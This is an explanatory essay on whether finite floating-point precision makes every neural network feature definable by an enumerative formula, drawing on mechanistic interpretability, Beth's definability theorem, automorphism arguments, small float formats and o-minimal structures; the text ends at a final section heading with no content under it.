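# Does finite floating-point precision make every neural network feature trivially definable?

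## Features, definitions and floating-point numbers

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as an image or text, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. Mechanistic interpretability studies those intermediate numbers to explain how a trained network arrives at its outputs. Its basic unit of explanation is the *feature*, a property that a network represents internally, such as the presence of a curve in a picture or the fact that a sentence is in French. Definability theory, a branch of mathematical logic, studies which sets and relations a formula can pick out using only a given stock of basic symbols, called its *vocabulary*. Together, the two fields raise the question of whether a network's features are definable, and in what vocabulary.

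One can ask whether features are definable in an idealised network, whose activations can be any real number. Actual networks run on computers, which store each number in a limited number of bits, so each activation takes one of finitely many values. This suggests that one could define a feature by listing every internal state that goes with it. Whether such a list makes the question of definability trivial depends on what one means by "feature" and "definition", both of which have several meanings.

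### Activation states

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives a notation for a network's computation. The input is a⁽⁰⁾ = x. Each layer l applies its own function to the list of numbers it receives, a⁽ˡ⁾ = f⁽ˡ⁾(a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾), and the last list is the output. A layer's *activation state* is the list of numbers it holds while the network processes one input. If the list has d numbers, the state is a point in d-dimensional space. In a language model, a layer holds one such list for each token (a word or piece of a word), so researchers usually pick a token position as well as a layer.

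The same input always produces the same state in a layer, provided the machine does its arithmetic the same way each time. But two different sentences may also produce the same state, because a layer can discard information, so the state does not always determine the input.

### What "feature" means

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers use the word "feature" for two kinds of thing. A feature can be something inside the network, such as a neuron or a direction in activation space, or a property of the input, such as positive sentiment. Philosophers call the internal item the *vehicle* of a representation and the property it stands for the *content*. Which contents a network represents and which vehicles carry them are separate research questions.

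On the content side, the most permissive definition counts any function of the input as a feature. Even ten possible inputs allow 1,024 different yes-or-no functions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) rejected this definition in *Toy Models of Superposition* because it did not fit the features that researchers had been finding. Those features looked like basic abstractions for reasoning about the data, and the same ones formed reliably in different networks. *Cat* and *car* also seemed to be features in their own right, whereas "cat + car" and "cat − car" seemed to be mixtures of features, although they too are functions of the input. Because this argument rests on observed features, it shows that the permissive definition includes far more than the researchers wanted to describe, but not that the definition is incoherent.

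Elhage and colleagues next considered defining a feature as a property that humans can understand. But they also wanted to include properties that nobody understands yet, such as a chemical structure that a system like AlphaFold might use to predict how proteins fold. They tentatively settled on a third definition, that a feature is a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron. They conceded that this is slightly circular. Under this definition, examining a single network also can't settle whether a property is a feature, because the answer depends on what other, larger networks would do.

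The most common vehicle for a feature is a direction in activation space. If features 1, 2, 3 and so on are present in an input with strengths x₁, x₂, x₃, then in a linear representation the layer's state is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …, where each W is a direction. Elhage and colleagues argued that this format suits neural networks because a neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs, which can pick out a direction in a single step. Joshi and colleagues list other vehicles, namely individual neurons, the nodes of a circuit, and the dictionary elements of a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites each state as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how the language model Llama reasons about cyclic concepts, mentions schemes in which the feature is an angle or a magnitude. *Understanding AI from the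 Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), accordingly defines a feature loosely as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it.

A feature can also be defined in terms of an algorithm. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) ask when a human-readable algorithm with named variables is a faithful simplification of the network's arithmetic. On this approach, a feature is whatever aspect of the network's state plays the part of one of those variables. Geiger and colleagues remark that we already know, in an obvious sense, all the low-level causal facts about a network, including every weight, but that knowing these facts doesn't give anyone an understanding of what the network is doing.

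When asking whether these are definable, it helps to treat them all as sets. A yes-or-no property of the input corresponds to the set of inputs that have it. A direction W, with a chosen threshold t, corresponds to the set of states a for which W·a > t. This set leaves out some information, since a direction also measures how strongly a feature is present. A definition's *extension* is the set of things it applies to.

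Any set of a layer's states determines a set of inputs, namely those that put the layer into one of those states. The inputs with a given property correspond to a set of states only if no input with the property produces the same state as an input without it, because the layer would then have lost the distinction between them.

### Characterising a feature by its effects

A set specifies when a feature is present, but not what the network does with it. Joshi and colleagues give the example that if a layer's state predicts whether a language model will refuse a request, then information about refusal is decodable from that layer, but the state does not necessarily cause the refusal. Characterising a feature causally means changing it, keeping the rest of the input the same, and observing what changes downstream.

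The usual experiment is the *interchange intervention*. The researcher chooses two inputs, a base and a source. While the network processes the base, the researcher replaces one part of its state with the value that part had on the source, and the network computes everything downstream from the altered state.

In a toy case, the proposed algorithm adds three numbers a, b and c by first computing S = a + b and then outputting S + c. The network has three hidden neurons. The first holds a + b, the second holds c, and the third also holds a + b but has an outgoing weight of zero. The network outputs the sum of the first two.

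- On the base input (1, 2, 5) the hidden state is (3, 5, 3) and the output is 8.
- On the source input (4, 6, 7) the hidden state is (10, 7, 10) and the output is 17.
- In the algorithm, setting S to its source value while keeping the base value of c gives 10 + 5 = 15.
- In the network, overwriting the first neuron gives the state (10, 5, 3) and the output 15, as the algorithm predicts.
- Overwriting the third neuron instead gives (3, 5, 10), and the output stays at 8.

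The third neuron tracks a + b perfectly, so judged by correlations alone it is as good a candidate for S as the first, but the intervention distinguishes them. Because the algorithm is fully explicit, we can predict the 15 before doing anything to the network. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) makes the same point with a small logical example.

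One swap is weak evidence, so researchers run many. *PLOT* (2026) defines the usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, as the fraction of tested base and source pairs on which the network's output after the swap agrees with the algorithm's. The test also requires an *alignment map*, a function that translates the network's states into the algorithm's variables. In the toy case, the map reads off the first neuron. In larger networks, a variable may be spread across many neurons that also serve other variables. Geiger and colleagues extend the method to these cases by translating the state into new coordinates, making the swap there, and translating back.

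### Implicit and explicit definition

The Encyclopedia of Mathematics, in its entry *Beth definability theorem*, introduces the distinction between two kinds of definition with a polynomial that has exactly one real root. Take x³ + x − 1 = 0. The left-hand side rises steadily as x grows, so exactly one real number α satisfies the equation (it is about 0.682). The equation is an *implicit definition* of α: a condition on an unknown that leaves one candidate. An *explicit definition* describes α by an expression in which α does not occur, and for this cubic there is one:

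α = ∛(1/2 + √(31/108)) + ∛(1/2 − √(31/108)).

Whether an explicit definition exists depends on the vocabulary. The equation x⁵ − x − 1 = 0 also has exactly one real root, but no expression built from whole numbers using arithmetic and roots equals it. Logicians use a broader notion of explicit definition, in which a formula φ(x) defines a new symbol P if it uses only the permitted vocabulary, does not contain P, and is true of exactly the things to which P applies. The formula "x⁵ = x + 1" then explicitly defines the root of the quintic if the vocabulary contains addition, multiplication and the number 1. An implicit definition of P is a set of conditions that mention P and allow it only one possible extension once everything else is fixed.

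This standard is undemanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) distinguishes three grades of adequacy. A definition is extensionally adequate if it has no actual counterexamples, and intensionally adequate if it has no possible ones. The highest grade also requires it to give the defined term the right sense. "George Washington is the first President of the United States" is only extensionally adequate. A formula that picks out the right set in one given structure has so far met only the extensional test too.

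In 1953 the Dutch logician Evert Beth proved that in first-order logic the implicit and the explicit coincide. First-order logic is the logic of "and", "or", "not", "for every x" and "there is an x", where x ranges over individual objects. A *theory* is a set of first-order sentences. A *model* of the theory is a structure, meaning a domain of objects with an interpretation of every symbol, in which all those sentences are true. Let T be a theory whose vocabulary consists of some symbols L and one further predicate P. In the formulation of van Benthem (2026), in *Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy*:

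- T implicitly defines P if any two models of T that have the same domain and interpret L in the same way also agree on P.
- T explicitly defines P if there is a formula φ(x), using only L, such that T implies "for every x, P(x) if and only if φ(x)".

Beth's theorem is that T implicitly defines P exactly when T explicitly defines P.

ten Cate and Comer (2025), in *Interpolation in First-Order Logic*, illustrate it with height. Given reasonable axioms, "tallest" has an explicit definition in terms of "taller than": the tallest person is the one whom nobody exceeds. The converse fails. Let three people stand in the order a, b, c in one model and a, c, b in another. Both models agree on who is tallest and disagree on who is taller than whom, so no formula about "tallest" could recover the ordering. The easy half of Beth's theorem licenses this way of refuting definability. The hard half guarantees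 that whenever an explicit definition is missing, some such pair of models exists. To prove it, ten Cate and Comer write the theory out twice, with P in one version and a copy P′ in the other. Implicit definability means that the two versions together force P and P′ to agree. Only finitely many axioms can be needed for that conclusion, and a result called Craig's interpolation theorem then supplies a formula in the shared vocabulary that lies logically between P and P′. That formula is the explicit definition.

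Both halves of the theorem are about all the models of a theory. For a single structure the equivalence can fail, and Andréka and Németi (2014), in *Definability Theory Course Notes*, give a clean example. Take the natural numbers with only the successor operation, which leads from n to n + 1. The condition "0 is even, and n + 1 is even exactly when n is not" leaves one possible set of even numbers. Yet no first-order formula about successor defines that set. The theorem survives because the sentences true in this structure have other models too, which contain, besides the ordinary numbers, an extra chain of elements with no beginning and no end. On the extra chain the alternation can go either way, so across all models the condition does not fix a unique set. (The theorem also fails if one admits only finite structures.)

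If the number line stops at 100, the structure is finite and an explicit definition of "even" is easy to write: x = 0, or x = 2, or x = 4, and so on up to x = 100, with fifty-one clauses in all. The vocabulary has no numerals, but successor is enough to describe each number, starting from 0, the only element that is not a successor. A definition like this, which lists every member of the extension and joins the entries with "or", is an *enumerative definition*.

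### Floating-point numbers

Computers approximate real numbers by floating-point numbers, a binary version of scientific notation. Each has a sign, an exponent that sets the scale, and a mantissa that holds the significant digits. The standard 16-bit format, half precision, spends 1 bit on the sign s, 5 on the exponent e and 10 on the mantissa m. For values of e from 1 to 30 the number is

(−1)ˢ × (1 + m/1024) × 2ᵉ⁻¹⁵.

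The exponent 0 is used for zero and very small numbers, and the exponent 31 for infinities and "not a number", the result of operations such as 0 divided by 0. Sixteen bits have 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible patterns, of which 63,488 represent finite numbers, including both +0 and −0. Another 16-bit format, bfloat16, is common in machine learning and gives 8 bits to the exponent and 7 to the mantissa. It has the same number of patterns but covers a wider range with less precision.

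Most arithmetic results fall between two representable numbers, so the machine rounds them, normally to the nearer one. In half precision, 0.1 becomes roughly 0.099976. The gaps between representable numbers widen as the numbers grow. They are 1/1024 between 1 and 2, but 2 between 2,048 and 4,096. The sum 2,048 + 1 is therefore exactly halfway between 2,048 and 2,050, and the usual rule for ties rounds it to 2,048. Adding 1 to 2,048 twice leaves 2,048, whereas adding 1 + 1 first and then 2,048 gives 2,050. The result of a long sum can thus depend on its *reduction order*, the order in which the machine adds the terms. Hardware often keeps running totals in a longer format, which reduces these discrepancies but does not eliminate them.

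A layer that holds d numbers in a 16-bit format has at most 65,536ᵈ activation states. For two numbers, the limit is about 4.3 billion. For 768 numbers, the width of the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2, it is about 10³⁶⁹⁹.

### The finiteness argument

The following argument applies to any feature F of a layer that holds d numbers, in one network running on one machine. A feature here means a set of that layer's activation states.

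1. Each number in a state is one of at most 65,536 bit patterns. The layer therefore has finitely many possible states, and F contains finitely many of them.
2. For each state in F there is a formula true of that state alone: "the first number is v₁, and the second is v₂, and … and the last is v_d". The vocabulary needs only a way to refer to each position in the list and to each possible value.
3. Joining these formulas by "or" produces one finite formula that is true of exactly the states in F. So F has an explicit definition.

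The same steps work for sets of inputs whenever there are finitely many possible inputs, as with images of a given size and colour depth or texts up to a maximum length. The argument applies to any set F, including the feature *cat*, the mixture "cat + car", and a set of states chosen at random. If all of these are definable, does the definability of a feature still depend on anything inside the network, either as it runs or as idealised over the real numbers, or is every feature trivially definable?

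## The case that finiteness makes every feature definable

The finiteness argument relies on a vocabulary with a symbol for every value a neuron can hold. Someone who doubts that *cat* is definable can reply that of course you can describe anything once you've named everything. A stronger version of the argument doesn't need those names. It starts from a theorem that gives an exact test of what a vocabulary can define in a finite structure, then shows that for floating-point numbers the single symbol "less than" is nearly enough.

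### Automorphisms

An *automorphism* is a rearrangement of a structure's elements that preserves everything expressible in its vocabulary. For example, a structure might have four points in a row, a, b, c and d, and a vocabulary whose only symbol means "is a neighbour of". Reversing the row swaps a with d and b with c. This is an automorphism because two points are neighbours after the reversal exactly when they were neighbours before. The only other one is the trivial automorphism, which leaves every point in place.

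Any formula that is true of a is also true of d, because the two points have the same position in the pattern of neighbours and a formula can describe only that pattern. The general proof is by induction on the length of the formula. Weinstein (2016), in lecture notes for a logic course, infers that an automorphism maps every definable set onto itself. A set is therefore undefinable if some automorphism maps one of its members outside it. The reversal maps a to d, which is outside {a}, so no formula defines {a}.

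The *orbit* of an element is the set of all elements that automorphisms can carry it to. The row has two orbits, the ends {a, d} and the middle {b, c}. By Weinstein's theorem, the definable sets in a finite graph are exactly the empty set and the unions of orbits, so a graph with k orbits has 2ᵏ definable sets. The row therefore has four definable sets among its sixteen subsets.

### From automorphisms to formulas

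The general theorem is that in a finite structure with a finite vocabulary, a set is first-order definable exactly when every automorphism preserves it. The induction just described proves that automorphisms preserve every definable set. The converse requires a formula for any set that every automorphism preserves. To find one, we first describe the whole structure in a single formula, which the *MT course notes*, a set of lecture notes on model theory, write out in full. With this formula, the proof takes four steps.

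1. List the elements as a₁, …, aₙ. Let ψ(x₁, …, xₙ) be the formula which requires that the x's are all different, that every element is one of them, and that each basic symbol holds among the x's in exactly the pattern in which it holds among the a's.
2. Suppose that b₁, …, bₙ, taken from the same structure, also satisfy ψ. Then the b's are the same elements in some order, and sending each aᵢ to bᵢ preserves every basic relation, so it is an automorphism.
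3. The formula "there are x₁, …, xₙ that satisfy ψ, and x = xᵢ" is therefore true of exactly the elements to which an automorphism can carry aᵢ. It defines the orbit of aᵢ.
4. A set that every automorphism preserves contains the whole orbit of each of its members. It is a union of finitely many orbits, so joining their formulas by "or" defines it.

In the row of points, ψ(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) requires four different points with x₁ next to x₂, x₂ next to x₃, x₃ next to x₄, and no other pair next to each other. Only two lists satisfy it, (a, b, c, d) and (d, c, b, a), so the condition "x comes first in such a list" is true only of a and d.

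The same proof works for sets of pairs, triples or longer lists, and features need this version because an activation state is a list. Van Gucht, in *BP-Completeness*, credits it to Bancilhon and Paredaens, who came to it in 1978 from databases. They wanted to know when some query can extract a given table from a given database. Van Gucht adds that Van den Bussche later derived the result from Beth's theorem, and the derivation is short. Let T be a sentence that describes the finite structure together with the set P, completely except for the identity of the elements. Two models of T with the same domain and the same basic relations can then differ only by a rearrangement that preserves those relations, which is to say by an automorphism. If every automorphism preserves P, the two models agree on P. So T implicitly defines P, and Beth's theorem supplies an explicit definition. (The theorem's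 failure over finite structures does no harm here, because T has no infinite models to leave out.)

The proof depends on finiteness. Weinstein shows by induction that the natural numbers with the successor operation have only the trivial automorphism. Zero is the only number that is not a successor, so an automorphism must leave it in place, and then 1, and so on. Automorphisms therefore preserve every set of numbers, including the even numbers, which no first-order formula about successor defines. To define them, ψ would have to be infinitely long. Rodrigues, Miranda Filho and de Souza (2004) recount in *Definability and Invariance in First Order Structures* how logicians explored languages that allow such formulas. Dana Scott proved that if the domain is countable, meaning its elements can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, such a language defines every set that automorphisms preserve. Rodrigues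 and colleagues construct a counterexample for uncountable domains.

### Ordering the floats

A finite set of distinct floating-point numbers, with "less than" as the only relation, has no automorphism except the identity. Gurevich and Shelah give a two-line proof of this in *On Finite Rigid Structures*. An automorphism carries the elements below x to the elements below the image of x, so x and its image have the same number of elements below them. No two elements of a finite linear order have the same number below them, so x is its own image.

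Logicians call a structure like this *rigid*. Every orbit in it has one member, so every float has a defining formula. We can build that formula by counting the values below the float. Let Bₖ(x) mean "exactly k values lie below x", which in full is "there are k different values below x, and every value below x is one of them". Each value satisfies Bₖ for exactly one k.

The argument extends to vectors. An automorphism that fixes every float also fixes every list of floats and every set of such lists. By the theorem, every set of activation states in a layer of d neurons therefore has a definition φ(x₁, …, x_d) in terms of order alone. This includes the set of states for which W·a > t, for any direction W and threshold t, even though the vocabulary contains no addition, multiplication, weights or names for values.

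### A toy layer written out

Suppose a layer has two neurons, each holding an 8-bit number. IEEE (2026), the engineering association that defined half precision, has drafted a standard for small machine-learning formats. Its editors, Fitzgibbon, Wintersteiger and Sarnoff (2026), describe it in *Novel Aspects of IEEE SA P3109 Arithmetic Formats for Machine Learning* as a family of formats with adjustable settings. One format in the family has 1 sign bit, 4 exponent bits and 3 mantissa bits. Its 256 patterns stand for one zero, one "not a number" (NaN), two infinities, and 252 other numbers from −224 to 224. The draft also orders all 256 values, with NaN at the bottom. In that order, 128 values lie below 0 and 192 lie below 1. The three largest finite numbers, 192, 208 and 224, have 252, 253 and 254 values below them.

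The layer has 256 × 256 = 65,536 states. Consider the feature "x + y > 400, with x and y both finite", where the sum is exact. In the terms of the previous section it is a direction, (1, 1), with a threshold of 400. Six states have it: (192, 224), (208, 208), (208, 224), (224, 192), (224, 208) and (224, 224). Its enumerative definition F(x, y) is

(B₂₅₂(x) and B₂₅₄(y))
or (B₂₅₃(x) and B₂₅₃(y))
or (B₂₅₃(x) and B₂₅₄(y))
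or (B₂₅₄(x) and B₂₅₂(y))
or (B₂₅₄(x) and B₂₅₃(y))
or (B₂₅₄(x) and B₂₅₄(y)).

The formula uses nothing but order and logic. If we strike out the third clause, or add one for the state (0, 1), we get another definition of the same kind, for a set that corresponds to no direction. The layer has 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ sets of states, a number with 19,729 digits, and each set has such a definition. None needs more than 32,768 clauses, because for a set containing more than half of the states one can list the states outside it and put "not" in front. (For layers of realistic width the lists are too long to write down.)

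### Causal features

A feature's effects in a finite network are also finite. This is a reply to anyone who characterises features by their effects and objects that all this defines only *when* a feature is present, not what the network does with it. Suppose that the rest of the toy network takes only this layer as input, and outputs 1 if the state is in F and 0 otherwise. An experimenter can overwrite the first neuron with any of 256 values. Let C be the set of states in which overwriting that neuron with 192 changes the output.

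- Three members of F are in C. The states (208, 208), (224, 192) and (224, 208) become (192, 208), (192, 192) and (192, 208), whose sums do not exceed 400, so the output drops to 0.
- The other members of F have y = 224, and stay in F after the overwriting.
- Outside F, the output changes only if the overwriting produces (192, 224). That happens for the 253 states in which y is 224 and x is anything except 192, 208 or 224.

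The causal property C is therefore also a set of 256 states, which one could list. A shorter definition is "exactly one of F(x, y) and F(192, y) holds", with B₂₅₂ used in place of the name 192.

Interchange interventions fit in the same way. There are about 4.3 billion pairs of a base state and a source state. For each pair, the output after the swap depends only on the state that the swap produces. A table with 65,536 rows, giving the output for every state, thus already contains the result of every possible swap in this layer. An alignment map is also a finite table when it translates the layer's states into an algorithm variable with finitely many values. Whether a given map passes every interchange test is then a matter of calculation, and if exactly one map passes, we can replace the description "the map that passes" with the map's own table. (Several maps may pass, and then the causal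 role does not choose between them.)

A network can also be described logically without a table. *Descriptive complexity for neural networks via Boolean networks* (Ahvonen, Heiman and Kuusisto, 2023) translates networks with floating-point numbers and piecewise polynomial activation functions into formulas of a rule-based logic with true-or-false variables. The size of the formulas grows only polynomially with that of the network. This strengthens the argument because it makes the mechanism definable as well as the results.

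Stochastic rounding, which rounds numbers up or down at random, is a smaller complication. The draft format that Fitzgibbon and colleagues describe permits it, so one state can lead to different outputs. If each rounding uses a limited number of random bits, adding those bits to the rows of the table makes the output determinate again, and the table is longer but still finite.

### Zeros and NaNs that order cannot separate

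The rigidity proof assumed that no two floats tie, but some do in the standard 16-bit formats. Intel's *Nios II Custom Instruction User Guide* (2020) documents the usual behaviour, in which the hardware treats −0 and +0 as equal, so neither is less than the other. A comparison is false if either side is NaN.

The ties matter because some special values have more than one bit pattern. *Taxonomy of Small Floating-Point Formats* (2025), from UW PLSE, a programming-languages group at the University of Washington, says that the standard scheme reserves every pattern whose exponent bits are all ones for infinities and NaNs. In half precision, that leaves 2,046 patterns for NaN. Swapping −0 and +0 preserves "less than", and so does shuffling the NaNs in any way. The 65,536 patterns therefore fall into 63,490 orbits, with one for the two zeros, one for all the NaNs, and one for each remaining number.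 By the theorem, no formula built from "less than" alone can define the set {+0}.

For a layer of two 8-bit neurons the effect is larger. With 4 exponent bits and 3 mantissa bits, the older scheme gives two zeros and 14 NaNs, leaving 240 values that can be singled out by order alone. Of the 65,536 states, 57,600 contain only such values. The remaining 7,936 include at least one zero or NaN, so none of them can be singled out this way. Zeros are common in networks because the popular activation function ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so the effect would matter even if NaNs were dismissed as symptoms of a fault.

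A slightly richer vocabulary closes the gap. Division separates the zeros, because 1/x is +∞ for +0 and −∞ for −0. For NaNs, Sourceware's *Floating-Point Comparison Functions*, part of a standard programming library's manual, describes a function, *totalorder*, that uses the sign of a zero and the spare bits inside a NaN. With that function as the basic symbol, no two patterns tie and the rigidity proof works. The draft format used for the toy layer has only one zero and one NaN, mainly because 256 patterns are too few to use any on duplicates. Ordinary "less than" is therefore enough for that format, since NaN is the only value that is neither below nor above anything.

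This exception refutes the claim that order always suffices, but it leaves the argument largely intact, because the missing distinctions are few and the machine's own operations can make them.

### Neurons without names

A more serious, unstated assumption is that the neurons have names. The vocabulary has no names for values, but the formula F(x, y) uses x for the first neuron and y for the second, so the order of the variables names the neurons. Without these names, much less is definable.

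Suppose the structure contains the two neurons, the 256 values and the 65,536 states, with a vocabulary that can express "state s has value v at neuron n" and "v is less than w". This vocabulary doesn't distinguish the two neurons, so swapping them and turning every state (x, y) into (y, x) is an automorphism. The states form 32,896 orbits. Of these, 256 contain a single state with equal entries, and the other 32,640 each contain a pair of states, (x, y) and (y, x).

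The set F remains definable because it contains the mirror image of each of its members. The set of states in which the first neuron holds the larger value is no longer definable, because its mirror image is the set in which the second neuron holds the larger value. The causal feature C is no longer definable either, because it contains (224, 192) but not (192, 224). This vocabulary also cannot describe overwriting "the first neuron". Only one in 2³²⁶⁴⁰ sets of states is still definable, although the structure remains finite.

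The loss of definability is greater with more neurons. In Weinstein's smallest example, a graph of four points with no connections, all 24 rearrangements of the points are automorphisms. The four points therefore form one orbit, and the only definable sets of points are the empty set and the whole set. The same would be true of four unnamed, interchangeable neurons.

Neurons in a real network differ in their weights. If the vocabulary includes weights, exchanging two neurons is an automorphism only if they have identical connections, and a description such as "the neuron with weight 0.5 from input 3" can identify a neuron without naming it. But which neurons can be distinguished depends on which weights the vocabulary includes. In the adding network of the previous section, the first and third hidden neurons differ only in their outgoing weights, so a vocabulary restricted to inputs and incoming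 weights cannot define which of them carries the sum that the network uses. Adding the outgoing weights to the vocabulary solves this.

Engineers number their neurons, and the computer stores them at numbered addresses, so a defender of the finiteness argument has a good answer for a particular network on a particular machine. But renumbering the neurons of a layer, and moving their weights along with them, gives a network that computes the same function if the arithmetic is exact. Even for a finite network, we have to decide whether the vocabulary for defining features may include the numbering.

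### The list needs an extension to copy

The argument takes a set F of states as given and constructs a formula for it. When a rule like "x + y > 400" defines F, it is clear which states to list. For the feature *French*, somebody has to decide whether each state belongs on the list, and the theorem doesn't provide a way to decide.

Part of the difficulty is that a network's inputs may not reach all of its states. Suppose the inputs put the toy layer into 60,000 of its 65,536 states, and we have classified them all, with no state shared by French and other text. This classification doesn't determine whether the other 5,536 states belong to the feature, so 2⁵⁵³⁶ sets agree with it on every input, each with its own enumerative definition. The choice among these sets matters because interventions can produce states that no input does. In the adding network, for example, the swap on the first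 neuron created the state (10, 5, 3). Anyone who defines a feature by a list of states and then tests it causally will need to know whether such states are on the list.

A feature's extension may also depend on things outside the structure. Under Elhage and colleagues' definition, it depends on other, larger networks. We could write down any of the toy layer's 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ sets of states, but we would first have to learn from those networks which sets to write down.

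The derivation from Beth's theorem depends on the same assumption. The sentence T that implicitly defined P fully describes the structure with P already marked in it. Beth's theorem gives a definition of P that doesn't use P, but we had to fix what P applies to before we could write T.

### What exactly has been proved

The result is an existence theorem. If we fix one network, one machine, its arithmetic, and a finite vocabulary under which the resulting finite structure is rigid, then for every set of activation states there is a formula true of exactly the states in that set. A single feature can be definable without rigidity, as long as every automorphism of the structure preserves it. If some automorphism does not, no formula in that vocabulary defines the feature, however long.

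Each set in each structure has a formula that defines it, but a different structure may need a different formula. B₁₉₂ picks out the number 1 in the toy format, but in half precision, ordered by *totalorder*, it picks out a NaN, because more than a thousand NaN patterns come before the first number. Sometimes no single formula works for every structure. Gurevich and Shelah constructed a class of finite rigid structures, all satisfying the same finite list of axioms, in which no single first-order formula defines a linear order on every member, even with the help of symbols for counting. By the automorphism theorem, each member still has its own formula that defines a linear order on it.

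## What definability over the real numbers asks, and what rounding changes

The finiteness argument works because a formula can be long enough to list any finite number of states. If a layer's activations can be any real numbers, the feature "x + y > 400" has infinitely many states, and a formula cannot list them because it is always finite. Even with a name for every real number, most sets of real numbers have no definition, because there are only as many formulas as real numbers, and there are more sets of real numbers than that.

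The automorphism theorem holds only for finite structures, so it can't support the argument here. The real numbers with order, addition and multiplication are rigid. An automorphism has to fix 0 and 1, so it fixes every fraction, and therefore every real number, because the fractions below a real number determine it. But some sets of real numbers are still not definable, just as some sets of natural numbers are not definable from successor.

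So anyone asking whether a feature is definable in an idealised network can reply that enumeration answers a different question. The strength of this reply depends on which sets formulas can define over the real numbers, and on how much of that still holds when a machine rounds the arithmetic.

### O-minimal structures

Suppose the vocabulary contains order, addition, multiplication and a name for each real number. The logician Alfred Tarski proved that formulas in this vocabulary define exactly the *semi-algebraic* sets, which are those described by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities combined with "and", "or" and "not". A polynomial in one variable that isn't zero everywhere has finitely many roots, and its sign can change only at a root. A definable subset of the line is therefore a finite union of points and intervals. Logicians call a structure on the real numbers *o-minimal*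 if all its definable subsets of the line have this form.

*Every Feedforward Neural Network Definable in an o-Minimal Structure* (Kratsios, Cousins and colleagues, 2026) describes such a structure by its definable sets instead of its formulas. The collection of these sets must contain every semi-algebraic set, along with all complements, unions, products and projections of its members. Complement corresponds to "not" in a formula, union to "or", and projection to "there is". For example, projecting the parabola x = y² onto the x-axis gives the set x ≥ 0, which the formula "there is a y such that x = y²" defines.

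The definition restricts only subsets of the line, but it has strong consequences in higher dimensions. *Fast approximation and learning of binary classification tasks in o-minimal structures* (Kinn and Petersen, 2026) builds on the fact that every definable set splits into finitely many *cells*. Roughly, a cell is either the graph of a smooth function or the region between two such graphs. If one formula defines a family of sets as its parameters vary, a single upper limit on the number of connected pieces holds for every set in the family.

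Alex Wilkie proved in 1996 that adding the exponential function to the vocabulary preserves o-minimality. Adding sine restricted to a bounded interval also preserves it. Adding sine on the whole line destroys it, because sine is positive on infinitely many separate intervals. It also makes the integers definable, which is impossible in an o-minimal structure because they are infinitely many isolated points. Sine is zero exactly at the integer multiples of π, so a formula can define the integers by dividing those points by π. Using the integers with addition and multiplication, formulas can define sets as complicated as the code numbers of all computer programs that eventually halt.

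### Networks built from definable operations

Kratsios and colleagues consider networks whose computation follows a fixed diagram without loops. Each node applies an operation, which may have adjustable parameters such as weights, to the values it receives. They prove that if every operation is definable in one o-minimal structure, then the whole network is definable in that structure too, as a function of its inputs and parameters together.

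The reason is that "there is" can link one operation to the next. Take a network with one input x, one hidden ReLU neuron with weight w and bias b, and an outgoing weight v. Its output is y exactly when the following formula is true:

there is a z such that y = vz, and either (wx + b ≥ 0 and z = wx + b) or (wx + b < 0 and z = 0).

Here w, b and v are variables, like x and y, so one formula describes every network of this shape. The same method describes a deeper network, using a longer formula with more intermediate values.

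Most standard operations qualify. ReLU, convolution, pooling and the usual normalisation layers are semi-algebraic. The sigmoid, tanh and the attention mechanism of transformers also need the exponential function. Positional encodings, which tell a transformer where each token stands in the text, are harder to handle because they often use sine and cosine. Kratsios and colleagues restrict the positions to a bounded range or to a fixed finite set. With finitely many positions, the encoding is semi-algebraic because one can list its values, so even the continuous theory defines a common component of language models by enumeration.

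The theorem extends to *deep equilibrium layers*, which compute their output by solving an equation. For example, a layer might receive x and return the number z for which z = x − z³. At x = 1 this is the cubic from the first section. For each x, exactly one z satisfies the equation, so the equation explicitly defines the layer. When an equation has several solutions, o-minimal structures of this kind allow a definable rule for choosing one.

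These results apply to a fixed architecture, with a fixed number of layers, neurons and input positions. They cover a recurrent network only if its loop has a preset maximum number of repetitions.

### Most features read off the network are already definable

The theorem undermines the reply it was meant to support. Let a be a layer's state in an idealised network with definable operations, and let a feature be present when W·a > t. This condition is a polynomial inequality, so the set of states that satisfy it is definable. The function from inputs to states is also definable, so the set of inputs that produce those states is too. The same holds if the feature is an angle between two activations, a region inside a sphere, or a comparison of two neurons.

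The same is true of many causal features, such as the set of states in which overwriting the first neuron with 192 changes the output by more than 1. As in the toy layer, the definition compares the output before and after overwriting.

None of these definitions uses finiteness. If a researcher specifies a feature by a definable rule, the feature is still trivially definable over the real numbers, because the rule is its definition. The idealised question is substantive when someone specifies the feature in another way, for example by a human concept, and then asks whether any formula in the vocabulary matches it.

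Over the real numbers, some features can't be computed by any network whose operations are definable in an o-minimal structure. Suppose the input is a single number, and we want the output to be positive for odd whole numbers and negative for even ones. The set of inputs for which such a network has positive output is a finite union of points and intervals. Beyond some number, then, either every input has a positive output or none does, so the network gets infinitely many whole numbers wrong, whatever its weights.

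In half precision there is no such obstacle to defining the odd numbers. Every representable number above 2,048 in magnitude is an even whole number, so the only odd numbers are the 2,048 from −2,047 to 2,047, and a formula can list them.

### Lists inside the continuous theory

That list is also a definition over the reals. Every finite floating-point number is a fraction whose denominator is a power of two, so it can be defined using only addition, multiplication and the number 1. A finite set of floating-point states is therefore a finite set of definable points, and listing its members still defines it when the network is idealised as continuous.

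The toy layer in the previous section had six states with x + y > 400. A list of those states and the inequality define the same set of machine states, but different sets on the plane of all real pairs. There, the list defines six isolated points, while the inequality defines a half-plane that also contains (200.5, 200). Someone who cares about the idealised feature can therefore reject the list because it has the wrong extension, without appealing to its length or ugliness.

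We can reject the list for this reason only if we have already decided what the idealised feature is. The sums of two finite values in the toy format jump from 400 to 416, so "x + y > 400" and "x + y > 410" select the same six states. The machine's states therefore don't determine which half-plane is the right idealisation. If the threshold is one of the network's weights, we can read it off, but if we know the feature only from examples, many definable sets fit them.

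### Bounds that do not grow with precision

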